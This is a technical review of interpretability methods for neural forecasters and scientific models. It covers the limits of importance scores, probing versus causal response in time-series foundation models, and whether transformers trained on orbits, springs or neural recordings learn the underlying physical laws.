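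Something similar may happen in trained networks. *Signal or noise?* compared networks trained on the same heart recordings from different random starting weights. All were accurate, but their score maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The paper takes this as a sign that the methods are inconsistent, since equivalent models should get similar scores. But networks can agree on ordinary recordings and still be different functions, as f₁ and f₃ are, so some of the differences between the maps may reflect real differences between the networks. In either case, a cardiologist should be careful about using one network's map to learn about the heart.

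### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It applies to scores that are complete, meaning they add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and linear, meaning the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the models' scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class of functions, a condition neural networks easily meet.

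Suppose the user wants to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near the current input, and has a rule for turning the score into an answer. Let a be the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the answer is yes, and b its worst-case chance when the answer is no. For some questions, the theorem implies that

a + b ≤ 1.

Guessing yes with probability p, without looking at the model, gives a = p and b = 1 − p, which also add up to 1. In the worst case, the score is therefore no better than guessing.

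Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not show whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the prediction. For example, two models could predict wear from temperature alone, both giving 0 at a baseline of 80 degrees and 10 at the current 100 degrees. The first model's prediction rises by 0.5 per degree throughout, while the second's rises to 12.5 at 95 degrees and then falls by 0.5 per degree. Both methods give temperature a score of 10 in each model, because the current prediction is 10 higher than the baseline prediction. But at 101 degrees, the first model predicts 10.5 and the second predicts 9.5.

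Despite the theorem, the engineer can answer this question in other ways. If she knows the model is linear, she can divide the score by the 20-degree difference to get the slope. For very small changes, the gradient gives the right answer, 0.5 for the first model and −0.5 for the second. She can also run the model at 101 degrees. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it with repeated runs of the model.

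The theorem concerns the worst case, so scores may still work well on many trained networks. It is compatible with Kechyn's results because a deletion test measures the effect of replacing readings, which is close to what his scores measure. The theorem does not cover FIT and Dynamask, whose scores do not add up to a difference in output, but that does not guarantee better answers to the engineer's question.

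### From a score to the machine

A high score supports a statement about one model, one series and one choice of replacement. For the model that computes thermal stress, the engineer could say that replacing the 100 degrees in hour 3 with 90 lowers the final stress value by 9, and she can check this with a single run. The score does not show that the model would respond the same way on another day, or that it computes stress rather than just counting hot hours.

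Importance scores are weaker evidence about the system being measured than about the model. Kechyn notes that a large score for promotions in a sales forecast means that the forecaster relies on them, not that promotions cause sales. Low scores can also mislead. Turbé and colleagues found that a network detected a heart-conduction disorder almost entirely from one lead, one of the recording's several signals, although cardiologists also look for signs of it in others. The other leads scored low because the network made little use of them, so their scores don't show that they are medically uninformative.

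An input can even have a high score when it has no statistical association with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* explains that SHAP, integrated gradients and several other methods give importance to such inputs if they are suppressor variables, which help a model remove noise from another input. Suppose a machine's failure depends only on the heat it produces, but its sensor measures that heat plus the temperature of the room. A good model subtracts the room temperature, which a second sensor measures. On an average day, the sensors show 80 and 20 degrees, and the model computes 60. If the room warms to 30 degrees, the sensors show 90 and 30, and the model still computes 60. If Shapley values are calculated by replacing inputs with their averages, the machine's sensor gets +10 and the room's gets −10. An engineer who read these scores as facts about the machine might conclude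 that a hot room protects it.

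## Does a forecaster use the dynamics its hidden states contain?

A probe's accuracy, unlike an importance score, doesn't depend on the model's output, so a probe can detect a temperature trend in the hidden states that the forecast ignores. Steering changes the forecast, but it doesn't show whether the forecast responds to a trend by the right amount. A stricter test compares the change in the forecast with the change that a different trend should have caused, which requires series whose true futures the researcher knows.

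### Two histories with one difference

Yang and colleagues generate each series twice from a known law, such as a straight line plus noise or a decaying oscillation. They change one parameter between the two versions and keep everything else the same, including the random noise. The difference between the two true futures is the reference change, r. They run the forecaster on both histories, and the difference between its forecasts is q. If random shocks keep disturbing the series, they set the future shocks to zero, since no forecaster could predict them.

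To compare q with r, they subtract from each its average over the forecast period and compute

u = ⟨q, r⟩ / ‖r‖²,

where ⟨q, r⟩ multiplies the two changes at each step and adds up the products. If u is 1, the part of q that follows r has the right size. If u is negative, the forecast moves the wrong way.

Suppose the machine warms by 1 degree per hour in one nine-hour history and by 1.2 degrees per hour in the other, and both histories pass through the same temperature at hour 5. The true future temperatures then differ by 1 degree at hour 10, and the difference grows by 0.2 degrees each hour after that.

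| Hour | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True change | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Forecast's change | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| True change minus its average | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Forecast's change minus its average | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The products in the last two rows add up to 0.10 and the squares of the centred true change add up to 0.20, so u is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. The forecast's slope should have risen by 0.2 degrees per hour but rose by only 0.1.

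Without subtracting the averages, u would be 0.87. The subtraction is justified because a forecaster that ignored the slope and only repeated the last reading would score 0.60 without it and 0 with it. But it also halves the median across the models and parameters in the main comparison, from 0.84 to 0.42. The forecasts usually moved most of the way to the right level but had the wrong shape.

Noise can also prevent any forecaster from inferring a parameter accurately, so Yang and colleagues compute the same coefficient for a conditional reference. This is an ideal forecaster that is given the law, the noise level and details such as a wave's phase, but has to infer the changed parameter from the history. The response score is the model's coefficient divided by the reference's, each averaged over several sizes of change. For slope, the reference coefficient is 0.995, so the forecaster in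 the table would score 0.50. For the persistence of a series that keeps returning to its mean, the reference coefficient is about 0.76, so a model coefficient of 0.38 would score 0.50.

The accessibility score is the correlation between a linear probe's estimates and the true parameter, divided by the same correlation for the reference's estimates. If these correlations are 0.90 and 0.92, accessibility is 0.98.

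### Nine forecasters

The main comparison covers nine foundation models and seven parameters, or 63 combinations. Accessibility was above 0.95 in 42 of them, but 20 of those 42 had a response below 0.5, including five with a negative response. Across all 63 combinations, the median response was 0.46, and only 15 responses were within 20% of the reference. The table gives the scores for two of the parameters.

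| Model | Slope: accessibility | Slope: response | Frequency: accessibility | Frequency: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Toto | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Sundial | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
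| TTM-R2 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

If the engineer's machine warmed 0.2 degrees per hour faster, TTM-R2's forecast would typically climb about 0.14 degrees per hour more slowly, even though a probe can recover the slope from the model's hidden states almost perfectly.

A linear probe can recover a slope equally well from the raw input, which makes the slope result less surprising. The width of a brief pulse is a better test because a linear probe fails to recover it from the raw readings. In the hidden states, the width's accessibility was 0.98 or 0.99 for every model, so the network's processing had made it easy to recover, yet no model's response exceeded 0.62.

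Where accessibility varies across models, it helps to predict response. For frequency, the models' rankings on accessibility and response had a correlation of 0.92. But accessibility is a poor guide to how response differs between parameters. In a law for heat that spreads inwards from a periodically heated surface, probes read the heating frequency almost perfectly, but no model's response to it exceeded 0.56. The diffusion time was harder to read, with accessibility between 0.62 and 0.89, yet six of the nine models had responses between 0.76 and 0.96.

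TimesFM 3 shows the opposite mismatch, with a nearly perfect slope response and a low probe score. When a history has a steep trend, the model fits a straight line and removes it before the series reaches the transformer. It later extends the line and adds it to the forecast, so the slope affects the forecast without passing through the hidden states the probe is applied to. Switching this step off raised accessibility to at least 0.998. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a parameter.

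Two output layers that share the same hidden states can respond differently. TimesFM 2.5 has two output layers on one network, one trained to predict the median and the other the mean. The coefficient for slope was 0.92 for the median layer and 0.65 for the mean layer.

### Editing the hidden states

A weak response could mean that the hidden states are unable to produce the right forecast. To check this, Yang and colleagues calculate how much each forecast value changes when each hidden number changes slightly. These rates form a matrix J, the Jacobian, and the required edit v is the one that minimises

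‖Jv − r‖² + λ‖v‖²,

where the second term keeps the edit small. They then add the edit to the hidden states and run the rest of the network. The median coefficient was 1.00, and the remaining error was only 6% of the reference change.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the edited states contained between 1,536 and 196,608 numbers and the forecast had only 16 values, which left plenty of freedom to find a suitable edit. Many edits were also applied at reduced strength and the result scaled up. For frequency, the typical strength was 19% of the full edit. The experiment therefore shows that the right direction exists close to the original state, but it does not always show that the full edit would produce the full response.

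A median of 16 shared directions was enough to keep 90% of the effect of the edits for different inputs. This compact structure mostly reflects how a layer controls forecasts in general, so it is weak evidence that the network has a small internal control for each parameter. Shuffling the targets, so that each input received the reference change belonging to another, also gave a median of 16. The correct and shuffled targets tied in 51 of the 63 combinations, and the correct ones gave a clearly more compact structure in only six.

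They also compared the required edits with how the hidden states change when the input changes. The median cosine similarity was 0.028, and 99.6% of the change caused by the input lay in directions that have no immediate effect on the forecast. They conclude that changing the input does not move the hidden states in the direction needed for the right response.

The low cosine does not establish this on its own. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the forecast depends only on the first. If the right response requires the edit (1, 0) and the input change produces (1, 36), the cosine is 0.028 and 99.9% of the change is irrelevant, but the forecast responds perfectly. The coefficient of the forecast change that the Jacobian predicts from the natural hidden change is more informative, and its median was 0.28. However, this coefficient is largely another measure of the weak response and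 doesn't explain it.

Across 16 combinations, moving the hidden states along a direction derived from the probe gave a median coefficient of 0.03, while a readout trained to predict the required edit from the unedited hidden state reached 0.59. The hidden states therefore contain some information about how to correct the forecast, but the direction in which a parameter is easiest to read is not the one that controls it.

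### Longer forecasts from two of the models

*Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes, 2026) applies a similar design to Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 but does not examine hidden states. It varies one parameter of a generator, holds the noise fixed, and estimates the same property from the 200-step history and the 200-step forecast. Both models preserved the wavelength of a sine wave at every setting from 5 to 100 steps.

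This appears to contradict their frequency responses of 0.64 and 0.46 in the table above. The difference probably comes from noise. Jander and colleagues used a wave 20 times as large as the noise, while Yang and colleagues used noise almost twice as large as the wave and included histories with less than one full cycle. In a cleaner test with two to eight cycles, Yang and colleagues found responses of 1.02 for Chronos-2 and 0.97 for TimesFM 2.5. Measuring wavelength can also miss a moderate error when the wavelength is long, because a 200-step spectrum has neighbouring peaks at 100 and 67 steps.

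Jander and colleagues also report that both models overestimate persistence. On the process xₜ = βxₜ₋₁ + noise, the forecasts became nearly flat lines, and the β estimated from them was too high. They recommend avoiding both models for such series. But a nearly flat line is close to the best forecast here, because a good forecast leaves out the unpredictable noise and so looks smoother than the history. If β is 0.3 and the last value is 1, the expected next values are 0.3, 0.09 and 0.03. Yang and colleagues, who compare forecasts with noise-free futures, found responses of 0.79 and 0.82 for the same two models on a similar process.

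The two studies agree about straight-line trends where they overlap. Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 continued upward and downward drifts in the right direction, although TimesFM 2.5 weakened them. Neither is among the models that reverse trends, so a study of only these two would not have found the reversals.

### What a common probe can read

In *Aionoscope*, Chemeris, Jin and Balestriero (2026) used linear probes to test what can be read from the hidden vectors of 37 time series models. They built each series from one to three of 14 components, such as trends, waves and spikes, and trained the probes on each model's hidden vectors, averaged over the whole series. For most models, the probes easily identified which components were present. Recovering the components' 34 parameters was much harder. The best model's average R² was 0.689, compared with 0.999 when the probe was given the true parameters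 as input. The table shows selected parameters from mixtures of three components.

| Parameter | Typical model's R² | Highest R² of any model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a sine wave | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Slope of a straight line | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Size of a level shift | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Time of a level shift | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Time of a spike | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Phase of a sine wave | 0.02 | 0.29 |

The models may still contain timing information despite the low scores for it. Chemeris and colleagues point out that averaging over positions removes much of the evidence about where something happened. Phase is also hard to score because 0 and 2π are the same point in a cycle but opposite ends of the scale. A linear probe would reach an R² of only 0.61 even on a hidden state that stored the sine and cosine of the phase exactly.

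A forecaster needs the phase to continue a wave correctly, and many do this well. On mixtures of two waves, the forecasts of six models that Yang and colleagues tested closely followed the shape of the ideal forecast, with R² between 0.92 and 0.97. The forecasts of Chronos-2, TimesFM and Toto, which appear in both studies, evidently depend on phase, although the averaged probe could barely recover it. Both studies found that recognising the type of signal is easier than recovering its parameters, and both warn that a successful probe doesn't show that the forecast uses the information the probe recovers.

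### Real series

Synthetic laws are much simpler than most real records, so Yang and colleagues also added known trends and waves to real ones. Probes still recovered the added component well, with a median correlation of 0.94. On hourly readings from electricity transformers, the response coefficient for an added trend was −1.40 when the trend was a quarter as large as the normal variation in the series, and −0.62 when it was equally large. For an added wave, it rose from 0.09 to 0.67. The coefficient for the stronger trend varied greatly with the background series, reaching 0.89 on electricity use and 0.71 on weather.

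In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) changed Toto's hidden states without changing its inputs. Using measurements from computer systems, they blended the hidden states of another series that was about to have a large spike into Toto's last layer. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen series. The series about to spike raised a probe's estimate of future spikes more than the random series did in about 66% of cases, but on average it gave the spikier forecast less than half the time. A similar experiment on MOMENT also moved the probe's estimate without consistently improving the forecasts.

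The result fits with the others, but it is weak evidence that Toto fails to use information in its hidden states. The probe explained only 11% of the variation in future spikes, no more than a probe on six simple statistics of the input. Mavani and colleagues recommend always making this comparison, which can favor either the hidden states or the input. Toto's hidden states were better than any model trained on the raw series for identifying how often a system took measurements, but far worse for identifying how many variables the series had.

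### When ignoring a trend is reasonable

A forecaster can have good reason to discount a parameter, because an apparent trend in a short or noisy history may be due to chance. In the drift test by Jander and colleagues, the true drift was at most 0.05 per step, but over 200 steps the noise alone typically produced an apparent drift of 0.07. Someone who knew the range of drifts in the test would project only about a sixth of the drift she measured. The weaker drift in TimesFM 2.5's forecasts may therefore be more sensible than the drift in Chronos-2's, although they recommend Chronos-2 for preserving the measured drift. Similarly, if a series reverses direction every 100 steps, a 200-step history contains only one reversal, which is too few to infer a regular cycle.

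The conditional reference largely rules out noise as a justification for the model's slope response of 0.11, provided that the line really continues. The reference uses the same noisy history as the model and still achieves 0.995 of the full slope response.

The reference is calculated from the fact that the line continues, which the model is not given. Suppose that 30% of the rising series in its training data kept rising at the same rate and 70% fell back just as fast. The average future slope would then be −0.4 times the past one, so a forecaster trained to minimise squared error should learn to reverse trends. A similar mixture could explain why TimesFM 2.5's two output layers disagree. If 60% of series continue and 40% level off, the best mean forecast keeps 60% of the slope, while the best median forecast keeps all of it.

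A forecaster that predicts even a slight reversion toward the average could produce the negative scores. At the end of a rising 256-step line, the series is above its average by about as much as it rises in 128 steps. If the forecaster predicts that the series will close 1.1% of this gap per step, its forecast will fall 1.4 times as steeply as the line rose. Time-MoE's forecasts after noisy straight lines fell at about this rate.

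Yang and colleagues checked whether the reversing models treat lines as mean-reverting. A probe on the hidden states classified 87 to 96% of the lines correctly and none as mean-reverting. But their mean-reverting series closed 10 to 70% of the gap to the mean at each step, so the check did not cover the slow reversion that would explain Time-MoE's forecasts.

The researchers also tested how much the reference changes when it has to infer the law from 11 candidates. This made little difference for four of the five parameters they examined. Withholding the other details from the reference mattered more, especially for pulse width, where its coefficient fell from 0.98 to 0.77. Dividing by 0.77 instead of 0.98 would raise the best model's response from 0.62 to about 0.79. The test did not include slope, and the researchers wrote the candidate laws themselves, so these may be very different from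 the models' training data.

The scores also have no upper limit. On growth that levels off, TimesFM 3's response to a change in growth rate was 2.33, more than twice the reference. Its ordinary forecasts of such curves were still close to ideal in both size and shape, so a response far from 1 doesn't always mean a bad forecast.

Examining the training data could settle much of this, but the evidence so far is indirect. Jander and colleagues note that Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 were trained largely on cyclical series, in which a long rise often precedes a fall. Both were also trained on synthetic trends, which may be why they continue straight lines. Neither study examined whether Time-MoE, TTM-R2 and Timer-XL were trained on fewer synthetic trends.

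Even if there were a sensible reason for the model to reverse trends, its forecast would be no safer for the engineer. If a worn bearing is steadily heating her machine, a model that treats most rises as temporary will predict cooling, even while a probe on its hidden states gives the correct rate of warming. She can check for this in advance by adding a known slope to her own records and running the forecaster on both versions.

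## Does an accurate forecast show that the mechanism was learned?

Even a forecaster that responds correctly to a changed trend or frequency, as some did in the matched-series experiments, may compute its forecasts by a different rule from the one behind the series. A sine wave shows how this can happen. Every sine wave with frequency w obeys

xₜ₊₁ = 2cos(w) xₜ − xₜ₋₁.

If the wave repeats every six steps, 2cos(w) is 1, so each value is the previous value minus the one before it. Starting from 0 and 1, the sequence is 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, and then it repeats. Copying the value from six steps earlier gives the same forecast as this rule at every step.

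Telling the two rules apart requires a history in which the amplitude changes, because both correctly forecast a wave that is twice as large throughout. Suppose a push doubles the wave, so that the latest two readings are 0 and 2. The two-step rule correctly forecasts 2, 0, −2, −2, while copying forecasts 1, 0, −1, −1.

Copying and the two-step rule also give different forecasts when the wave is damped. If the amplitude shrinks by a tenth at every step, a wave that starts at 0 and 1 would reach 0.53 on the seventh step. Copying forecasts 1 and the two-step rule forecasts 0.66, both too high because neither method accounts for damping.

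### Forecasting by copying

Some foundation models, such as Chronos, copy stretches of their input. In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) turned copying into a standalone forecasting method. The method finds the closest earlier match to the last few readings and repeats what came next. On 135 simulated chaotic systems with histories of 512 readings, it beat Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE, Moirai and DynaMix on forecast error and the long-run statistics described earlier.

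| Data | Copying | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated turbulent flow | 0.403 | 0.382 (Moirai) |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.684 (Moirai) |
| Coupled electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 (Chronos) |
| Simulated coupled oscillators | 0.004 | 0.004 (Moirai) |

The copying method contains no laws governing hearts or circuits, so a similar score from a foundation model is not evidence that the model has learned any. TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt often drift to the average instead of copying. Chronos beats the copying method when the history is short, probably because it continues local trends.

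The error from copying is roughly proportional to L^(−1/d), where L is the length of the history and d is the dimension of the attractor. For d = 2, halving the error takes four times as much history. A forecaster that has learned the rule needs only enough history to work out the current state.

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) shows that Chronos-Bolt's tendency to preserve repetition can improve or worsen its forecasts. The tendency made it more accurate than TimesFM on a constructed series in which a chaotic stretch occurs twice. In another series, stretches of a steady wave alternated with stretches of a growing one. Chronos-Bolt concentrated on the steady wave and forecast badly, while TimesFM did better. The cyclical training data that Jander and colleagues pointed out may encourage this bias toward repetition.

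### A transformer that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a very accurate forecaster had learned a law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It received the planets' positions, with each coordinate assigned to one of 7,000 bins, and predicted their next positions. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999.

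The researchers designed an inductive bias probe to test whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to learn some rules rather than others when many fit its examples. The researchers fine-tuned the network on a few examples of a new task whose answers depend only on the system's state, then examined its answers for other inputs. They repeated this with many random tasks.

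Take a counter that moves along a row of five squares, starting on the first. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end on the second square. If each square gets a random label of 0 or 1, a network that has learned to track the square should give both sequences the same label. The probe has two measures:

- Respecting states: how often inputs that lead to the same state get the same answer.
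- Distinguishing states: how often inputs that lead to different states get different answers.

A network that always outputs 0 would respect states perfectly but distinguish none of them. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative network's. The LSTM is a recurrent network. In the board game Othello, the state is the position of all the pieces.

| Network | Squares: respecting | Squares: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
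|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The pretrained networks predicted a legal move every time on the squares and about 90% of the time in Othello. Yet pretraining on Othello did not improve the transformer's scores on the probe. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. This makes sense because training on the next move rewards only distinctions that affect that move, just as training on temperature does not reward a network for representing thermal stress.

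For the orbits, the researchers used 100 random tasks based on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones. The researchers also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and used symbolic regression to fit a formula to its predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). A comparison model that received the true state gave the correct law every time.

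The five formulas are good evidence that the network's predictions share no common law, but weaker evidence that it applies five separate laws, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple one. Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance, and cos(cos(2.19m₁)) stays between 0.54 and 1 whatever the mass is.

The test also required the transformer to predict force, which is proportional to the planet's mass, and the positions barely reveal that mass. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to accelerate, so its orbit is almost the same as a lighter planet's. The comparison model was given the mass, while the transformer had to infer it. Even a forecaster that had learned Newton's laws perfectly would therefore struggle to predict forces in new solar systems. Its predicted forces should still weaken with distance, but the transformer's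 did not.

Another objection, made in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), is that fine-tuning corrupts physical knowledge already in the network. But in Othello, networks that scored better on the probe also learned new tasks about the board more successfully, so the probe measures something useful about how a network will adapt.

### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure on the way the transformer received its data. Rounding sorts the coordinates into bins, each with its own vector that starts out random, so the network has to learn that bins 3,000 and 3,001 are neighbours. A linear probe on the released network's vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. In their smaller experiments on sine waves, doubling the number of bins required about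 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

The researchers therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the past positions during training fixed this, and the forecasts became more accurate than those made from bins. But the network still didn't represent forces precisely until they limited it to the last two positions.

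| Positions the network can use | R² of the force | R² of the ellipse's parameters | Long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | more accurate |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the first network is Newtonian because it computes a force, and that the second is Keplerian because it fits an ellipse to past positions and predicts the next position along it.

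A readable force is weaker evidence than it seems. Over a short time step Δt, the planet's acceleration a, which is the force per unit of mass, satisfies

rₜ₊₁ − 2rₜ + rₜ₋₁ ≈ a Δt².

On a circular orbit of radius 1, with the time step of 0.2 that Liu and colleagues used, this formula gives an acceleration of 0.997 instead of 1. The force is therefore almost a weighted sum of the two input positions and the correct forecast. A probe could find it in any network whose hidden state holds these three positions, even if the network had only memorised where planets go next. To show that the network computes with the force, researchers would have to change the encoded force and measure how the forecast changes. Raising the force by 0.5 should move the predicted next position by about 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02.

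The better forecaster was the less Newtonian one mainly because of noise. To continue a path from two positions, a network has to estimate the velocity from their difference. If each coordinate has an error of 0.1, as in one of the training settings, the straight-line continuation 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ is off by about 0.22. With a hundred positions, much of the noise cancels out. But a forecaster that applied Newton's law exactly would also use the whole history, because it would first need to estimate the current position and velocity. Using a long history is therefore not a sign that a network hasn't learned the law.

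The two descriptions are also equivalent on these data. Each orbit was that of a single planet around a sun of the same mass, so the planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine its velocity. The networks could therefore be following the same dynamics in different coordinates. Two positions are sufficient only because the mass is fixed. They determine the velocity but not the strength of the sun's pull, so a network limited to two positions would fail on the varied solar systems in the original experiment.

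Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training data. Their probes don't test this or show that the network would pass the inductive bias probe. The study does make a strong case that rounding the coordinates harmed the original transformer, so that model's failure is not evidence about transformers in general.

### Finding the method a network uses

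Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, went a step further with the wave from the start of this section. They trained 25 small transformers to predict the position and velocity of a frictionless spring, with a different frequency and time step in each series. If A is the matrix in the spring's equation, a network could use any of three known methods to compute the next state:

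- The linear multistep method combines several past states, using AΔt.
- The Taylor expansion adds up powers of AΔt.
- The matrix exponential multiplies the current state by e^(AΔt), which gives the exact answer.

The researchers looked for each method's matrices in the hidden states. They then replaced a hidden state with one rebuilt from these matrices alone and checked whether the network could still predict.

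| | Multistep | Taylor | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² when reading the matrix | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Largest share of hidden-state variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that beat guessing after the replacement | 44% | 44% | 72% |

A probe alone would have supported all three methods, partly because their matrices are closely related. The other two matrices were about as readable in artificial hidden states built only from the matrix exponential as in the real networks. Rebuilding the networks' hidden states from the exponential gave about a tenth of the error of rebuilding them from the other matrices. Changing the time step inside the exponential changed the forecasts as expected.

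The evidence was much weaker for a spring with friction. The best R² for the exponential fell to 0.54, and the exponential explained at most 16% of the variation in hidden states. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the frictionless spring, and even there they can't rule out that the networks combine the exponential with another method.

### When the data determine the rule

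If several mechanisms fit the same data equally well, no amount of probing can show which of them the real system follows. A mechanism is identifiable if the data rule out all the others. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, give a simple case. Let the activity z of a network of nerve cells follow

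τ dz/dt = −z + Bz + noise,

where B contains the strengths of the connections and τ is the time a cell takes to lose most of its activity without input. Assume that the network is stable, that independent random noise of equal strength reaches every cell, and that τ is known. Also assume that the researcher records every cell without error for an unlimited time. If S is the covariance matrix of the activity, the standard estimate of the connections is

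B̂ = (BS)S⁻¹ = B,

so the data determine every connection exactly.

If the researcher records only some of the cells, the same estimate becomes

B̂ = (PBSPᵀ)(PSPᵀ)⁻¹,

where P selects the recorded cells. The matrices no longer cancel, and the error can be large. Take a chain of 100 cells in which each passes its activity to the next, and let τ be one second. None of the cells excites itself. If the researcher records only the last one, the formula gives it a self-connection of 0.91, and the fitted model holds its activity for 11.3 seconds. The real cell forgets within about a second and stays active only because the hidden cells keep feeding it.

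Qian and colleagues found that a model can reproduce recordings well and still get the mechanism wrong. They studied two larger networks that add up an incoming signal over time. One held its memory with a line attractor, a line of resting states along which the activity stays wherever the input has moved it. The other used a chain, with no line attractor. They recorded 5% of the cells in each network and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both appeared to contain a line attractor. In each model, activity in the slowest variable lasted more than 64 times as long as in the next slowest, and some researchers infer an attractor from a factor of two. Fitting the models to past observations together with current ones did not distinguish the circuits either. When the recorded networks were nonlinear, the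 fitted models also contained resting points and repeating cycles that the networks did not have.

When the true connections were symmetric, as in the standard line attractor, the fitted models correctly identified whether an attractor existed. But a neuroscientist doesn't know in advance whether the circuit she recorded has symmetric connections. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* inferred a line attractor from real recordings. According to that study, a definitive test requires perturbing the activity experimentally.

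Known interventions can also make hidden states identifiable. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the data determine the hidden state up to an affine map (a linear mixture plus a shift). Two of the conditions are that different hidden states never produce the same noise-free recording and that the relation between states and recordings is smooth in both directions. The proof also covers Gaussian measurement noise. The first condition fails for the photographed pendulum, and it can fail in a brain study when researchers discard the channels next to the stimulating electrode.

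### The right state with the wrong rule

A model's hidden state may match the real one even if the model has the wrong rule for how that state changes. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) tested this on the Hodgkin-Huxley model of a nerve cell. That model explains the cell's electrical currents with three hidden variables, called gates, that open and close as the voltage changes. Zang and colleagues trained networks on simulated currents and voltages, but not the gates. They then fitted a simple map from each network's hidden state and the voltage to the true gates, and used it to compare the network's rule of change with the real one.

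The table gives the results for the fastest gate when the experimenter controls the voltage.

| Hidden variables | R² of the gate's value | R² of its rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.11 |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because the voltage alone predicts the gate with an R² of 0.976. The second column shows that the networks had not recovered the law. High scores were possible on this test, since two disguised versions of the true equations scored 0.995 and 0.970.

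Fast variables make this gap likely. If a gate settles with a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in its value can cause an error of 0.1 per millisecond in its rate of change. With a time constant of 5 milliseconds, the error in the rate would be only 0.002 per millisecond. Zang and colleagues caution that their results apply only to their networks and maps, and to a simulated cell.

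Another comparison used two models that discover equations, only one of which received the experimenter's commands as an input. The gates could be read equally well from both models, with an R² of about 0.74 in new experiments. But when the experimenter controlled the voltage, the model with the commands predicted the rate of change with an R² of 0.63, while the model without them had an R² of −0.12, worse than always predicting the average.

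Knowing which parts of a system are connected can help a model learn the mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish, so the true circuit was known. In an unrestricted model, one group of cells' activity came from connections within the group, although in the true circuit it depended on input from another group. This model produced false oscillations after a strong disturbance. A model given a map of the possible connections, but not their strengths, recovered the pattern of strengths and closely followed the true return to rest.

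### Disturbing an AI weather model

Weather models are a harder case because nobody can alter the real atmosphere and rerun the same day. Researchers can alter the model's inputs, however, and compare its response with known physics. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) tested Pangu-Weather by adding local disturbances to long-term average conditions, which are smoother than any weather in the training data. The model responded realistically in all four experiments. For example, hurricanes no longer formed when the researchers removed the moisture from the air. The researchers had expected a disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in training required signals to take time to travel, as they do in the real atmosphere.

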